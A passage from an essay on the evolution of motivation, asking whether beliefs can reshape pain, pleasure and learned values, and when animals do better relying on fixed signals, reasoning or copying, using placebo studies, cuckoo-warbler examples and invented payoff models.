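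This was a development project, not a controlled trial. The equipment was unreliable, and a patient who had heard several false alarms had good reason to ignore the next one. People who had lived for years without feeling in their hands may also have stopped thinking of them as something to protect. But the patients wanted to keep their fingers and knew how they were losing them, so the project is still good evidence that wanting the right thing and knowing the facts may not be enough to prevent injury. Even a person who directly values a healthy body needs something to detect damage and make her stop what is causing it.

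### Beliefs that change how things feel

Beliefs can change pain and pleasure, which is a problem for the idea that these feelings protect us because beliefs can't change them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, thinks pleasure and pain are less protected from belief than vision is, and finds this puzzling. Philosophers have long argued that vision should be encapsulated, meaning that beliefs can't influence it, because an animal needs to see what is there and not what it expects. Beliefs do seem to have little effect on what we see. But an animal has just as much need to register accurately what is good or bad for it, so we might expect pleasure and pain to be equally well protected.

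Carruthers distinguishes these effects from ordinary conditioning. With conditioning, if a doctor gives someone a real painkiller and secretly reduces the dose, a pill with no drug in it can still relieve the pain, even after the patient learns the truth. Other animals show this effect too. Carruthers is interested in cases where being told something changes how an experience feels the first time, before the person has had any chance to learn from it.

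The best-known example is a 2008 study in which Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave 20 people wine in a brain scanner and told them a price for each wine. Some wines were given at two different prices, such as $10 and $90. People said they liked the same wine more at the higher price, and a region at the front of the brain that tracks how pleasant things are was more active. The areas that first process taste showed no such change. So the price seems to have changed how much people enjoyed the wine without changing the taste signal.

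Twenty people is a small sample, but later work supports a more limited version of the result. In 2021, Christoph Werner and colleagues reported on a public wine tasting with 140 participants. The participants found a cheap wine more pleasant when its label gave a high price, but they found an expensive wine no less pleasant when its label gave a low one.

The size of a placebo's effect on pain depends on how researchers measure it. Carruthers cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) which found that placebos, treatments with no active ingredient such as sugar pills, had very large effects on pain. But in 2010 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche reviewed medical trials that compared a placebo with no treatment, and found an average effect on pain of only 0.28 standard deviations. If patients' scores on a 100-point pain scale have a standard deviation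 of 25, that is 7 points. Some of that difference could come from patients who report less pain out of politeness.

Part of the difference probably comes from what people believe. Laboratory experimenters often assure participants that the cream or pill is a powerful painkiller, and may add conditioning. Patients in a medical trial usually know they have only an even chance of getting the real drug. A manipulator would be more like the laboratory experimenter, so the higher figures are also relevant here.

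In 2018 Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues combined data from 20 brain-imaging studies of placebos, with about 600 healthy participants. Placebos reduced people's pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations, but a pattern of brain activity that tracks painful heat fell by only 0.08. This pattern doesn't capture everything about pain, and Carruthers could reply that his claim concerns how bad pain feels, which may depend on other activity. But as with the wine, belief seems to change the person's evaluation of the incoming signal much more than the signal itself.

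Carruthers also says that depressed patients who take placebos improve by 40% or more. That figure overstates what belief does, because many of them would have improved anyway. Carruthers's later book, *Innateness in Mind*, gives a figure that combines placebo effects with spontaneous recovery.

### Stories about strangers, and rules

Beliefs also affect how we feel about other people. In 2006 Aiden Gregg and colleagues told participants about two invented groups, one good and one bad. They measured automatic preferences by how quickly participants paired each group with pleasant and unpleasant words. One short story was enough to produce a preference for the good group. When participants were later told that the groups' roles were reversed, they changed what they said about the groups, but their automatic preferences changed much less.

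So one belief can create a reaction that is hard to remove with another. This would help a manipulator, because a lie that Ruth no longer believes could still affect how she feels. But Jeremy Cone, Melissa Ferguson and other psychologists have since found that automatic reactions can change quickly under the right conditions. In a 2015 experiment, Thomas Mann and Ferguson told participants about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, and the participants reacted badly to him. When they learned that the houses had been on fire and he was rescuing children, their automatic reaction reversed. New information seems to work better when it changes the meaning of the old information than when it only contradicts it.

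Children can acquire such reactions from a single sentence. In an experiment that Carruthers cites, children's automatic attitudes changed when they were told "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad", but not when they repeatedly saw the two groups paired with good and bad things. This suggests that telling a child what to value can work better than training the child with rewards.

Carruthers thinks norms work the same way. When a child comes to believe that an act is forbidden, she believes it is bad, and that belief makes the act feel bad. Other people's approval and disapproval then strengthen the feeling. As evidence, he points out how quickly children learn and enforce rules. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, an adult showed three-year-olds how to play a simple, arbitrary game. When a puppet played it differently, many of the children objected, although the puppet's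 mistake didn't harm them.

The children clearly cared about the rule, but they may not have valued it for its own sake. Some may have wanted to please the adult or enjoyed correcting a puppet. The evidence would be more convincing if people kept a rule to their own disadvantage when they were sure nobody would find out. Even then, the experiment would have to rule out that the feeling came from years of praise and blame.

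The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes roughly this in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), a reply to her critics. On her account, we inherit general learning processes that many other species share, rather than mechanisms specifically for learning norms, and children build the rest by talking and reasoning with the people around them. If Heyes is right, the leader of Ruth's community needs time and control over who praises Ruth, because announcing a rule isn't enough. Carruthers replies to accounts of this kind that children take up norms too quickly and reliably for gradual conditioning to explain. But Heyes's account also includes explicit reasoning, so the speed counts against it less than he suggests.

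### Why feelings would be open to belief

Carruthers answers his puzzle by looking at how people lived before farming. In his account, a typical tribe had around 1,000 adults in bands of about 30. Tribes differed greatly in their food, rituals and rules, but members of the same tribe valued much the same things. A child had to learn those values quickly. Some values contained knowledge that would be dangerous to acquire by trial and error, such as which plants were poisonous. Others had no use in themselves, but anyone who didn't share them risked being ridiculed or excluded, and so losing partners and mates.

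Belief alone might not have been enough. A child who knew that a plant was poisonous but still found it appetising would have to resist it every time, much as Brand's patients had to make themselves obey a buzzer. Disgust keeps her from eating it more dependably. Similarly, a person who follows a rule only to avoid punishment has to be constantly on guard, and others may notice that she is insincere. So Carruthers proposes that humans evolved a general mechanism that turns beliefs about what is good or bad into feelings.

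This generality matters to his argument because some effects of belief seem useless. Feeling less pain from a twisted ankle, for example, seems unlikely to help anyone, since they might walk on it too soon. He therefore treats the placebo effect on pain as a by-product of a mechanism that evolved for learning values.

Carruthers makes the same claim about the choice effect, people's tendency to prefer an option because they believe they chose it. In one study he describes, people pressed a button in response to flashes on a screen, and the researchers told them they had chosen, say, Paris over London. They then rated Paris more highly as a holiday destination. Carruthers suggests that people infer from their supposed choice that Paris must be better, and that this belief changes their feelings. He says nobody has tested this explanation.

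Other researchers think the placebo effect is useful in its own right. Pete Trimmer and colleagues argued in 2013 that fighting an infection takes a lot of energy, so an animal that is starving or in danger should wait until conditions improve. A sign that help has arrived could then be a good reason to start. Carruthers replies that the body could respond to such a sign without any change in how pain feels. Steinkopf proposed in 2015 that visible symptoms are requests for help, which can stop once help is on its way. Carruthers answers that this would explain why someone stops groaning, but not why they feel less pain.

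Carruthers's arguments against two other explanations are weaker. The first explanation is that placebo effects are a by-product of the large human cortex. Carruthers says that more intelligent people should then have stronger placebo responses, and he knows of no evidence that they do. But if every human cortex is large enough to produce the effects, differences between people might not matter. The second is that humans evolved to manage their own emotions, for example by telling themselves that an insult was unintended. He points out that adults often need coaching to do this well and that young children are bad at it, whereas placebo effects take no effort.

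A simpler explanation may be enough for pain and wine. Christian Büchel and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the brain treats pain as an estimate, which it makes by taking a weighted average of signals from the body and what it expects. Rayo and Robson used the same kind of average to combine inherited and local information. Suppose the signals from Ruth's ankle indicate damage of 6 out of 10, she expects 2, and the signals get three-quarters of the weight. Her pain is then 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. If the signals are so clear that they get 95% of the weight, her pain is 5.8. An animal with noisy nerves benefits from using other evidence, which would explain why belief has some influence on pain. But this account doesn't explain why being told that something is forbidden makes people value avoiding it.

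Carruthers's theory is a problem for the protection argument. He knows of no good evidence that beliefs change feelings in this way in any other animal, and humans are the only animals that can lie to each other in sentences. If manipulation through beliefs were the main danger, our feelings should be the best protected of any species, but they appear to be the least protected. Perhaps most of what our ancestors heard from their own tribe was useful enough to outweigh the lies. Selection would then have left us open to persuasion, with our judgement about whom to believe as protection.

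### Brief changes and lasting ones

To exploit someone's feelings for long, a manipulator has to change them lastingly. Price seems to affect how people rate a wine only when they know the price. When Plassmann's participants tasted the wines again about eight weeks later without seeing prices, they rated the same wine equally whatever price they had seen before, so their tastes hadn't changed. Similarly, Carruthers says that people who resist a cigarette by thinking of the smoke as disgusting can weaken the desire at the time, but that this doesn't by itself change the value they have stored.

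Other changes last longer. Carruthers cites a study in which the choice effect was still detectable after three years. A 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate immediate effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, in studies that had ruled out the possibility that people chose what they already preferred. The options were ones people had rated about equally to begin with, so the result doesn't show that people can be tricked into loving what they used to hate.

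Learned values can also survive when they seem to have gone. If a rat learns that a tone means food and then hears the tone many times without food, it stops responding. But if the tone is paired with food again, even once, the old response can return immediately. Carruthers takes this to mean that the rat kept the original value but learned that the tone was worthless for now. If people are similar, Ruth could leave her community, lose her desire to obey its leader, and regain that desire after one warm welcome.

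The strongest evidence that belief can produce a lasting change in pain comes from a 2022 trial by Yoni Ashar and colleagues. They studied 151 people with long-term back pain for which doctors could find no clear physical cause. One group had four weeks of therapy that taught them to think of the pain as a false alarm from the brain rather than a sign of injury. Another group received an injection that they knew was a placebo, and a third continued their usual care.

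| Average pain, from 0 to 10 | After treatment | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Placebo injection | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Usual care | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The effect was large and most of it lasted a year. But the therapy involved more than hearing a claim, since patients also practised moving without fear and could learn from experience that it did no damage. They knew which treatment they were getting, which may have influenced their ratings. Most importantly, the researchers had chosen people whose pain probably wasn't tracking an injury. The trial shows that a belief can help to turn off that kind of pain, but not that it could keep someone comfortable on a broken leg for a year.

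No placebo or story has produced anything like Tanya's condition. If genes isolate any signal from belief, the signal of damage to the body is a good candidate, because a burn is bad for people in every tribe and a child doesn't need to learn from others that it should hurt. The right tastes in food, attitudes to strangers and rules of conduct depend on where a person grows up. These values seem easiest to change by persuasion, and the changes can last.

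So the third premise is roughly true of pain from injury but mostly false of learned values. The leader of Ruth's community can do little to change how the hot water feels, though his assurances might dull the pain slightly. But he can make her want to obey more than she wants to take her hand out. Her remaining protection is that the penance will hurt again tomorrow, which gives her a reason to question him that doesn't depend on what he has told her.

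## Which environments favour which mechanism

Whether an animal does better with fixed signals or with beliefs depends on its environment. A fixed signal protects Ruth's pain from her leader's manipulation, but it also makes a warbler feed a cuckoo. The features of an environment that matter most are how stable the link is between a cue and fitness, how much other agents gain by deceiving, how useful it is to learn from others, and how fast new methods of manipulation appear.

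### When one cue is not enough

The philosopher Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) gives the best-known account of how deception shapes minds. As *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains, Sterelny begins with the simplest way of controlling behaviour, a detection system, which links one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air like the one a striking toad makes. Such a system uses few resources and works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate the things that matter to the animal.

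He calls an environment translucent when the link between cues and important facts is complicated, and hostile when other organisms complicate that link because they gain from doing so. For example, some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that approach.

Sterelny argues that translucent and hostile environments can favour robust tracking, which means using several cues to track one state of the world. When reed warblers decide whether to throw out an egg, they use its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. Suppose that 1 nest in 20 contains a cuckoo's egg, and that an odd-looking egg is four times as likely in such a nest and a cuckoo sighting five times as likely. An odd egg alone raises the chance that the nest contains a cuckoo's egg from 5% (odds of 1:19) to about 17% (4:19),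 and a sighting as well raises it to about 51% (20:19). If cuckoos evolve better-matching eggs, the egg's appearance becomes less informative, but the warbler can still use sightings.

Yet the same warblers rely on much cruder cues once the eggs hatch, perhaps because a bird that wrongly rejects an egg loses only that egg, while one that refuses to feed its own chicks loses the whole brood. So deception alone doesn't guarantee robust tracking. Sterelny likewise predicts that selection will favour finer discrimination only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and the means are available.

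Cameron Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled when it pays to use cues at all. (Cameron Turner is not the Alex Turner who argued about the genome.) In their main example, a jellyfish that can't detect predators swims briskly all the time. One with a sensor can slow down when it seems safe, but it will miss some predators, and sensors use energy. A blowfly's retina takes 8% of the fly's energy. The sensor pays if

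energy saved in safe moments − harm from missed predators > cost of the sensor

Suppose that slowing down in every safe moment would gain the jellyfish 0.9 and missing every predator would lose it 2. A sensor that is right 80% of the time in both situations gains 0.72 and loses 0.4, so it is worth having if building and running it takes away less than the difference, 0.32. If missing every predator would lose 9, the same sensor loses 1.8, and the jellyfish should ignore it and keep swimming. Or it could flee at much fainter cues, so that it misses only 2% of predators but still slows down in about 35% of safe moments, which gains 0.32 and loses 0.18. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, selection can therefore favour a strong bias towards the less harmful mistake, even in an animal with good senses.

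### From drives to preferences

Robust tracking improves an animal's beliefs, but a well-informed animal might still want only to feel good. In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny (2001) objected to treating belief and preference as "a package deal". He pointed out that an animal could represent the world in some detail and still act on a simple hierarchy of drives.

A drive, such as thirst, signals that the body has moved away from a healthy balance. Sterelny uses "preference" to mean motivation based on a representation of the outside world, which an animal can use in planning. This is close to direct valuing, although he doesn't ask whether the animal wants the represented state of the world for its own sake.

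Sterelny thought selection favoured preferences less strongly than beliefs. The parts of a body gain nothing by deceiving one another, so selection should make thirst an honest signal. A built-in ranking of drives can then settle most conflicts between them. Preferences become worth having when an animal has many possible actions, when its needs change or new ones appear, when it has to balance several needs instead of obeying the strongest, and when the reward for acting isn't immediate. He was confident that humans and their close extinct relatives had preferences, but thought preferences control only part of behaviour even in humans.

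Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that these advantages separate preferences from drives. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark, and for a while reaching it can reward other behaviour even when no food follows. So birds and mammals with ordinary drives can acquire new wants. The strongest drive also doesn't have to take over completely, since a hungry animal can eat and watch for predators at the same time. Papineau concludes that humans value more things than other animals because they can represent more things. If so, an environment that favours a richer world model also widens the range of things an animal can learn to value through reward.

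He also argues that even sophisticated desires depend on feelings. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliott, who had lost his emotional reactions to real and imagined events and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without reaching a decision. The case suggests that desire without feeling may not lead to action, but it doesn't show that people desire the feeling itself.

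Spurrett disputes Sterelny's premise that signals inside the body are clear. The body can be translucent to its own brain, meaning that its signals can be ambiguous even when no hostile agent interferes with them. The response of salt receptors, for example, depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. Temperature signals are just as complicated because the ratio of cold to warm receptors varies across the body. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks have four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal therefore needs something like robust tracking to monitor its own condition. Drugs and parasites add a difficulty that Spurrett doesn't discuss, because they let outsiders interfere with signals that Sterelny expected to be reliable.

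Spurrett adds that an animal could know its needs perfectly and still not know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in energy, time and risk. A fixed ranking of drives is quick, but other animals can exploit it. He proposes instead that selection fixes what an animal finds rewarding, and that the animal learns from experience which actions bring those rewards. This mixed design would cope better with change than a fixed ranking. However, it is not direct valuing, because the animal represents the return from acting.

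Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences of this kind could have evolved before beliefs. His evidence is a type of learning program that keeps a score for each action in each situation and adjusts it whenever the reward differs from the prediction. Its choices improve even though it has no model of what leads to what. Spurrett admits that such programs often get help that no animal would. A chess program, for example, may be given the position of every piece, so it doesn't have to recognise them by sight. Still, where rewards change but there is little deception, this kind of learning may give an animal all the flexibility it needs.

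### What it costs to represent a goal

Schulz, who defended Sober and Wilson, thinks flexible motivation evolved mainly because it saves effort. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* summarises the argument of his book *Efficient Cognition* (2018). He accepts that an animal that represents its goals decides more slowly and needs more concentration than one that acts by reflex. But a purely reflexive animal needs a separate response for every situation that matters.

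A few reflexes are easy to maintain. *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making*, from the University of Kansas, gives the example of cleaner ants that carry anything smelling of oleic acid to the refuse pile, whether it is dead or alive. But suppose the right response depends on five levels each of hunger, thirst and tiredness, and on which of four foods is nearby. An animal that relies on reflexes then needs a response for each of 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 situations. An animal that represents its goals can work out a response from a few values when it needs one. If one of the foods becomes poisonous, this animal has to change one value, whereas the reflexive animal has to change 125 responses.

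On Schulz's account, an animal benefits from representing goals when the right response depends on many perceptions, when it can compute that response easily, and when the environment changes fairly often. For example, an ape can be invited to join a coalition in many different ways, but to choose between coalitions it may need to consider little more than each one's size and its own rank, and it often has time to decide.

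In a review of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that a reflexive animal doesn't store or consult a table of responses. Its reflexes use energy, but Schulz offers no way to compare that with the effort of working something out. This is a serious gap, and the example of 500 situations above doesn't fill it, because it gives the number of responses and not the energy they use. Schulz's point about change holds up better, because an animal that has to relearn 125 responses one at a time will probably make more mistakes, however much energy its brain uses.

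Simple choices may not need a world model. Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, derives the best possible rule for choosing actions and considers when a simpler method would do as well. An animal with one sensory reading and two possible actions only has to compare the reading with a few thresholds, and an elaborate model would choose no better. Moving around in three-dimensional space is harder to simplify because there are so many possible actions and so much to keep track of. By this reasoning, a fixed signal is enough to make an animal pull its foot off a thorn, but not enough for it to plan a route home.

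### When it pays to copy others

People also save effort by copying other people's beliefs and habits. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a model to show why copying can spread without leaving anyone better off.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the right behaviour is worth 10 points. Some people discover it for themselves, losing 3 points in the process, and end up with 7. Others copy someone from the previous generation and lose nothing. In 10% of generations, the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong. The first copier therefore gets the right behaviour 90% of the time and averages 9 points. But as copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, whose behaviour may have been out of date for generations. When about 74% of people copy, copiers and discoverers both average 7 points, the same as everyone did before copying began.

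Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that this result holds when the only benefit of copying is avoiding the burden of learning. Copying can raise the average if it also makes people's own learning less burdensome or more accurate. People might trust their own evidence when it is clear and copy when it isn't, or start from what they have copied and improve it. In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues modelled people who copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour fails. If testing the copied behaviour subtracts 0.5 in the example above, everyone ends up with the right behaviour, and the average is 10 − 0.5 − (0.1 × 3) = 9.2.

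Now suppose that copying sometimes passes on a harmful idea that reduces its holder's payoff by 20. The first copier's payoff is then 9 minus 20 times the chance of this, which is more than the 7 from learning for oneself as long as the chance is below 10%. So being open to other people's views can be beneficial even when some of those views are very harmful. But if the environment changes in 25% of generations, the copier's payoff before subtracting this harm is 7.5, and the limit falls to 2.5%. The limit falls further if learning for oneself becomes easier.

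Testing a copied behaviour raises the limit only if its harm is noticeable. Someone who copies a bad fishing method will notice within days that they are catching no fish, but a parent who copies a neighbour's refusal to vaccinate may see nothing wrong for years.

It also matters whom people learn from. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Richerson and Boyd pointed out that ideas which pass only from parent to child do badly if they reduce the number of children. Ideas from teachers, priests and other admired people can spread even if they have this effect. A child who learns from many adults has access to more useful knowledge than one who learns only from her parents, but is also more exposed to parasitic memes. Richerson and Boyd think this helps explain why birth rates fell in modern societies, where people outside the family have much influence.

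### An invented comparison

A small model can put deception, accuracy and effort on the same scale. Its numbers are invented. A correct act is worth 10 and each successful manipulation costs 20, so

average payoff = 10 × chance of a correct act − running cost − 20 × chance of manipulation

| Mechanism | Correct | Running cost | Manipulated | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal | 70% | 0 | 2% | 7 − 0.4 = 6.6 |
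| Cognitive assessment | 90% | 0.5 | 2% | 9 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 8.1 |

Suppose others get better at corrupting beliefs while the fixed signal is still spoofed 2% of the time. Cognitive assessment does better than the signal until they corrupt beliefs 9.5% of the time, almost five times as often as the signal is spoofed. At that rate it earns 9 − 0.5 − 1.9 = 6.6, the same as the signal.

Cognitive assessment can also lose its lead without any increase in manipulation. If both rates of manipulation stay at 2% but the signal is correct 85% of the time instead of 70%, relying on the signal yields 8.5 − 0.4 = 8.1, the same as cognitive assessment. Above 85%, the animal would do better to rely on the signal and save the effort of thinking.

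The appetite models of Samuelson and Swinkels had no manipulators, and this model includes them only crudely. Real manipulators respond to their targets, so if more animals relied on beliefs, manipulators would put more effort into corrupting beliefs. The model also treats each manipulation as a separate event, although a single harmful idea can distort thousands of decisions and spread through a whole town. It averages gains and losses, which understates the danger of a manipulation that kills, because a dead animal gains nothing from later correct acts. Finally, the model only compares ways of registering success, so it doesn't show whether the animal should want a feeling or a state of the world.

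### A forager, a band and a city

| Feature | Solitary forager | Small foraging band | Modern city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between cue and fitness | Often stable for many generations | Stable for pain, variable for local foods and customs | Often broken, as with sweetness |
| Gain from deceiving | Mainly to predators, prey and parasites | Limited, because people know one another | Large, because one message can reach millions |
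| Usefulness of learning from others | Low | High | High, but hard to check |
| New methods of manipulation | Appear as other species evolve | Appear occasionally | Appear every year |

If sweet foods have been rich in energy for thousands of generations, an adult bear feeding by itself on berries may well judge them correctly by taste more than 85% of the time, and thinking harder about each berry would be wasted effort. But the bear may need several cues to find prey that hides. So it can use beliefs to find food and a fixed signal to value it.

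People in a small foraging band can learn from one another which roots are poisonous, so cognitive assessment is much more accurate than one person could make it by trial and error. A neighbour also has a reason not to sell useless drops, because he would have to go on living with his customers. The invented rate of 2% may suit such a band better than 9.5%, but nobody has measured either. A whole band can also share a harmful belief without anyone having lied.

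In a modern city, drugs and ideas both change faster than genes. In the earlier drug example, a protective gene took about 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to reach half the population. The European Union's drugs agency recorded 41 new drugs in 2022. The archaeologist Charles Perreault, who studied the pace of cultural change, estimated in 2012 that ancient technologies changed about 50 times as fast as animals' bodies in the fossil record. An advertiser can now compare two versions of a message in an afternoon.

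Whether a city full of propaganda favours fixed signals depends on how much less reliable those signals have become. If drugs, sweeteners and other false cues now spoof the fixed signal 12% of the time, it earns only 4.6, and cognitive assessment keeps its lead as long as others corrupt it less than 19.5% of the time. People can also correct beliefs quickly. A warning about a new drug can spread as fast as the drug itself, whereas a weaker liking for it would have to evolve. But a warning helps only people who trust its source, and someone like Ruth's leader can prevent that trust.

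What people want also matters more in the city. In a foraging band, Tom has few easy ways to end his distress about a crying baby other than looking after it, so he and Ruth behave much alike. In the city he can use earplugs, get drunk or put on headphones, none of which would tempt Ruth. She is more at risk from people who sell false cures or teach new values, who are also more common in a city. Reward seeking should therefore do worst where substitutes for the real event are easy to get, and direct valuing should do worst where somebody else controls what people hear and what they are praised for.

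### Why a mixture can do better than either

An animal in the invented model could use both mechanisms and compare their results. Suppose it has only two possible acts, and the signal and the assessment make mistakes independently. If they agree, the animal acts. Otherwise it stops to check, which reduces its payoff by 1 but always reveals the right act and any manipulation.

Both mechanisms favour the wrong act at the same time in only 3% of decisions (0.3 × 0.1), so the animal is right 97% of the time, which is worth 9.7. Assessment reduces this by 0.5, and checking in about 37% of decisions reduces it by another 0.37. The animal catches a manipulator who fools only one mechanism, and separate manipulators will fool both at once in only 0.04% of cases. The average payoff is about 8.8, compared with 8.1 for assessment alone and 6.6 for the signal alone. Using both remains the best option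 as long as each check reduces the payoff by less than about 3. An animal being chased by a predator has no time to check, and might do better to rely on one mechanism.

The advantage depends on how the animal combines the two mechanisms. If either one alone could trigger an action, a manipulator would need to manipulate only one, and the rate of manipulation would roughly double to 4%. Drugs can exploit this kind of combination, since a strong enough craving can make people act against their better judgement.

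Mixtures also help because what an animal must track changes at different speeds. Boyd and Richerson's work suggests that genes can keep up with slow changes, that copying others suits changes that are too fast for genes but slow enough for the last generation's knowledge to still be useful, and that people have to rely on their own experience when changes are faster still. Genes can therefore make burns painful, and reward can train Ruth to care about a baby who stays hers for life, but she has to check for herself whether the baby has a fever today.

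A manipulator can still defeat a mixture by corrupting both parts together. The leader of Ruth's community tells her to obey and has people praise her when she does, so her beliefs and feelings agree and nothing prompts her to check. If others fooled both mechanisms at once in 2% of decisions, the invented mixture would earn about 8.4. At around 4%, it would do no better than an animal that relied only on assessment and was corrupted 2% of the time.
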